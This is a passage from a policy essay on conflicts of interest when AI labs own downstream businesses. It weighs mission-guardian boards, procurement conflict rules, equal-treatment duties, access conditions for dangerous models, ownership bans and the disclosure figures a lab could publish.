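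| Body | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop internal use? | Can it overrule a subsidiary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Directly only in special cases, otherwise by replacing directors | Same limits | Only through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes | Probably, but the scope of its approval right isn't public | On safety, if OpenAI controls the subsidiary |
| Alphabet's board | Yes | Yes | Yes |

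A legal power to protect a company's mission may fail the first time it is seriously used. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who know of only three companies that have given guardians of the company's mission power over investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. A year later, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

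Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a similar defeat. They preferred Anthropic's arrangement, at least under the terms before its listing, because a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the Trust, which would discourage the trustees from going too far. That is a sensible way to avoid a destructive fight, but if trustees back down whenever investors strongly object, the Trust will be least able to insist on caution when it would cost investors the most.

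Sharma suggests a test of whether a board could order a delay in practice. Before each launch, the finance chief would work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts and staff pay. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. If the figures show that a delay would cause a financial crisis, the board's formal power to delay a launch may have little practical effect.

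### Government procurement rules

American agencies already have rules for suppliers whose advice might serve their other businesses. Officials look for three problems:

- A company may learn things from one contract that give it an unfair advantage in bidding for another.
- It may help write the requirements for a contract that it wants to win.
- It may have to judge its own products or those of a related company.

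Suppose the Pentagon hired xAI to compare bids for a satellite network, and SpaceX was one of the bidders. A favourable assessment from Grok could be worth far more than xAI's fee. An information barrier can prevent unfair access to information. But the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, has held that a barrier does little to address impaired judgement, because the whole company has the conflict, not only the staff who do the work. The same reasoning applies to a lab that evaluates a model its own drug unit needs.

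These rules can change what companies own. In 2009 Congress told the Pentagon to tighten them for major weapons programmes, and Northrop Grumman sold its advisory business, TASC, for $1.65 billion that year. Northrop would otherwise have risked losing more valuable contracts to build weapons. But agencies can waive the rules. The rules also protect only the government's own purchases, so they wouldn't stop a lab from giving its defence unit an unreleased model or weakening the safeguards on a civilian model.

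### Serving rivals on equal terms

A duty to treat competitors equally would apply to civilian customers too. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose barring labs from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. A lab could not cut off a customer for competing with it, or use a customer's data to copy that customer's product. They compare these rules with the duties American law once imposed on railways and telephone companies.

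Current contracts give labs much more freedom. Brookings quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use the service "to build a competing product or service" without approval. Read literally, that could cover a drug company whose medicine competes with one of Anthropic's. Anthropic isn't known to have used the clause this way, but each business a lab buys could extend such a clause to more customers.

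American antitrust law offers customers little protection, because even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with its competitors. Europe's Digital Markets Act restricts large platforms that favour their own services, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

Equal treatment would remove much of the gain from foreclosure. It wouldn't make a lab test more thoroughly, publish more results or wait longer before a release, so the lab could still give every drug company a dangerous model too soon.

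### When equal access is dangerous

Suppose a lab gives a biology model without safeguards to its own drug unit, and a neutrality law entitles 40 competitors to the same model. If each company has a 0.1% annual chance of letting it reach somebody dangerous, the total annual risk rises from 0.1% to about 4%. The lab could also comply by withdrawing the model from its own unit, which would be safer but might delay useful medicines.

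Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the lab met three conditions:

1. It publishes its reason before the restriction takes effect.
2. It admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors.
3. It publishes the technical conditions for wider release and reviews them regularly.

These are sensible, but they mostly concern outsiders. A lab could meet all three while its own drug unit used the model without any checks. Besanson also proposes that a lab's own products get the same quality of service as outside customers, but an unreleased model has no public service to compare with.

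A better rule would require equal conditions for access instead of equal access. The lab would write down the security, monitoring and staff checks that every user must pass, including its own units. If only five organisations could safely hold the model, the lab's unit would count towards the five and would have to show that its need was as strong as its competitors'.

Someone other than the AI lab would have to judge the applications, since a drug company shouldn't have to describe its secret research to a competitor. The United States already does something similar for dangerous pathogens. Any laboratory that holds them must register with the government, and its staff must pass security checks, whoever owns it.

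A lab might respond by declaring fewer abilities dangerous, or by claiming that only its own staff could meet the conditions. Outside evaluators with access to the lab could check both. The lab should also have to show why a competitor failed to meet the conditions, because the lab holds most of the evidence.

### Banning ownership

The most drastic remedy is structural separation, a ban on owning both the model and the business that uses it. The lab could then no longer profit directly from favouring its own unit, so nobody would have to detect each instance of favouritism. Besanson calls separation a "last resort" because it eliminates the savings from doing both jobs in one company. Brookings opposes a ban because labs bring useful skills to applications, especially coding.

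The main safety drawback of separation is that the lab loses the incentive to prevent the model's errors. In the earlier extension of Tsoy's model, selling the drug unit would reverse the extra investment in safety data that ownership brought. The nuclear plant sales are a reason not to overstate this loss, but a lawmaker who bans ownership to prevent misuse should expect some loss of reliability.

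A ban would also be easy to evade if lawmakers wrote it narrowly. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods that they produced or owned, to stop them from favouring their own coal. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry a coal company's goods if it merely owned shares in that company, although the court later ruled against railways that used such companies as a front. A ban on lab-owned drug companies would have to cover subsidiaries, as well as cases where one person controls both a lab and a separate drug company, much as Elon Musk controlled xAI and SpaceX before they merged.

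A ban on owning downstream businesses would have to cover some contracts too. A lab that sold its drug unit in exchange for half of the unit's future profits would keep much of its incentive to loosen safeguards. But banning all profit-sharing contracts would rule out many ordinary research partnerships.

The case for a ban therefore depends on the sector. It is fairly strong for trading firms, where secrecy is most valuable and a lab's announcements can move the prices of assets its own unit trades. It is weaker for rare-disease drugs, where a lab has few competitors to exclude and a ban might make it abandon work that nobody else would fund.

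### Facts a lab could publish

A lab could show whether ownership had changed its conduct without revealing its medicines, trades or weapons. The figures would have to cover the period before it bought the business as well as after, and include a similar sector where it owned nothing. Otherwise a change that affected every customer might look like an effect of ownership. The most useful facts would be:

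- the date on which each owned unit, partner and independent customer first got each model, and with which safeguards;
- how many safeguard exceptions each group requested, how many the lab granted, and how long it took to decide;
- how many competitors applied for restricted access, how many the lab refused, and why;
- the speed and error rates of identical requests from owned units and independent customers;
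- how often managers overruled the safety staff, and whether an owned business had asked them to;
- which of the people who decide on releases have pay, shares or another job that depends on a downstream business;
- how many evaluation results the lab withheld for commercial reasons, and how many for security.
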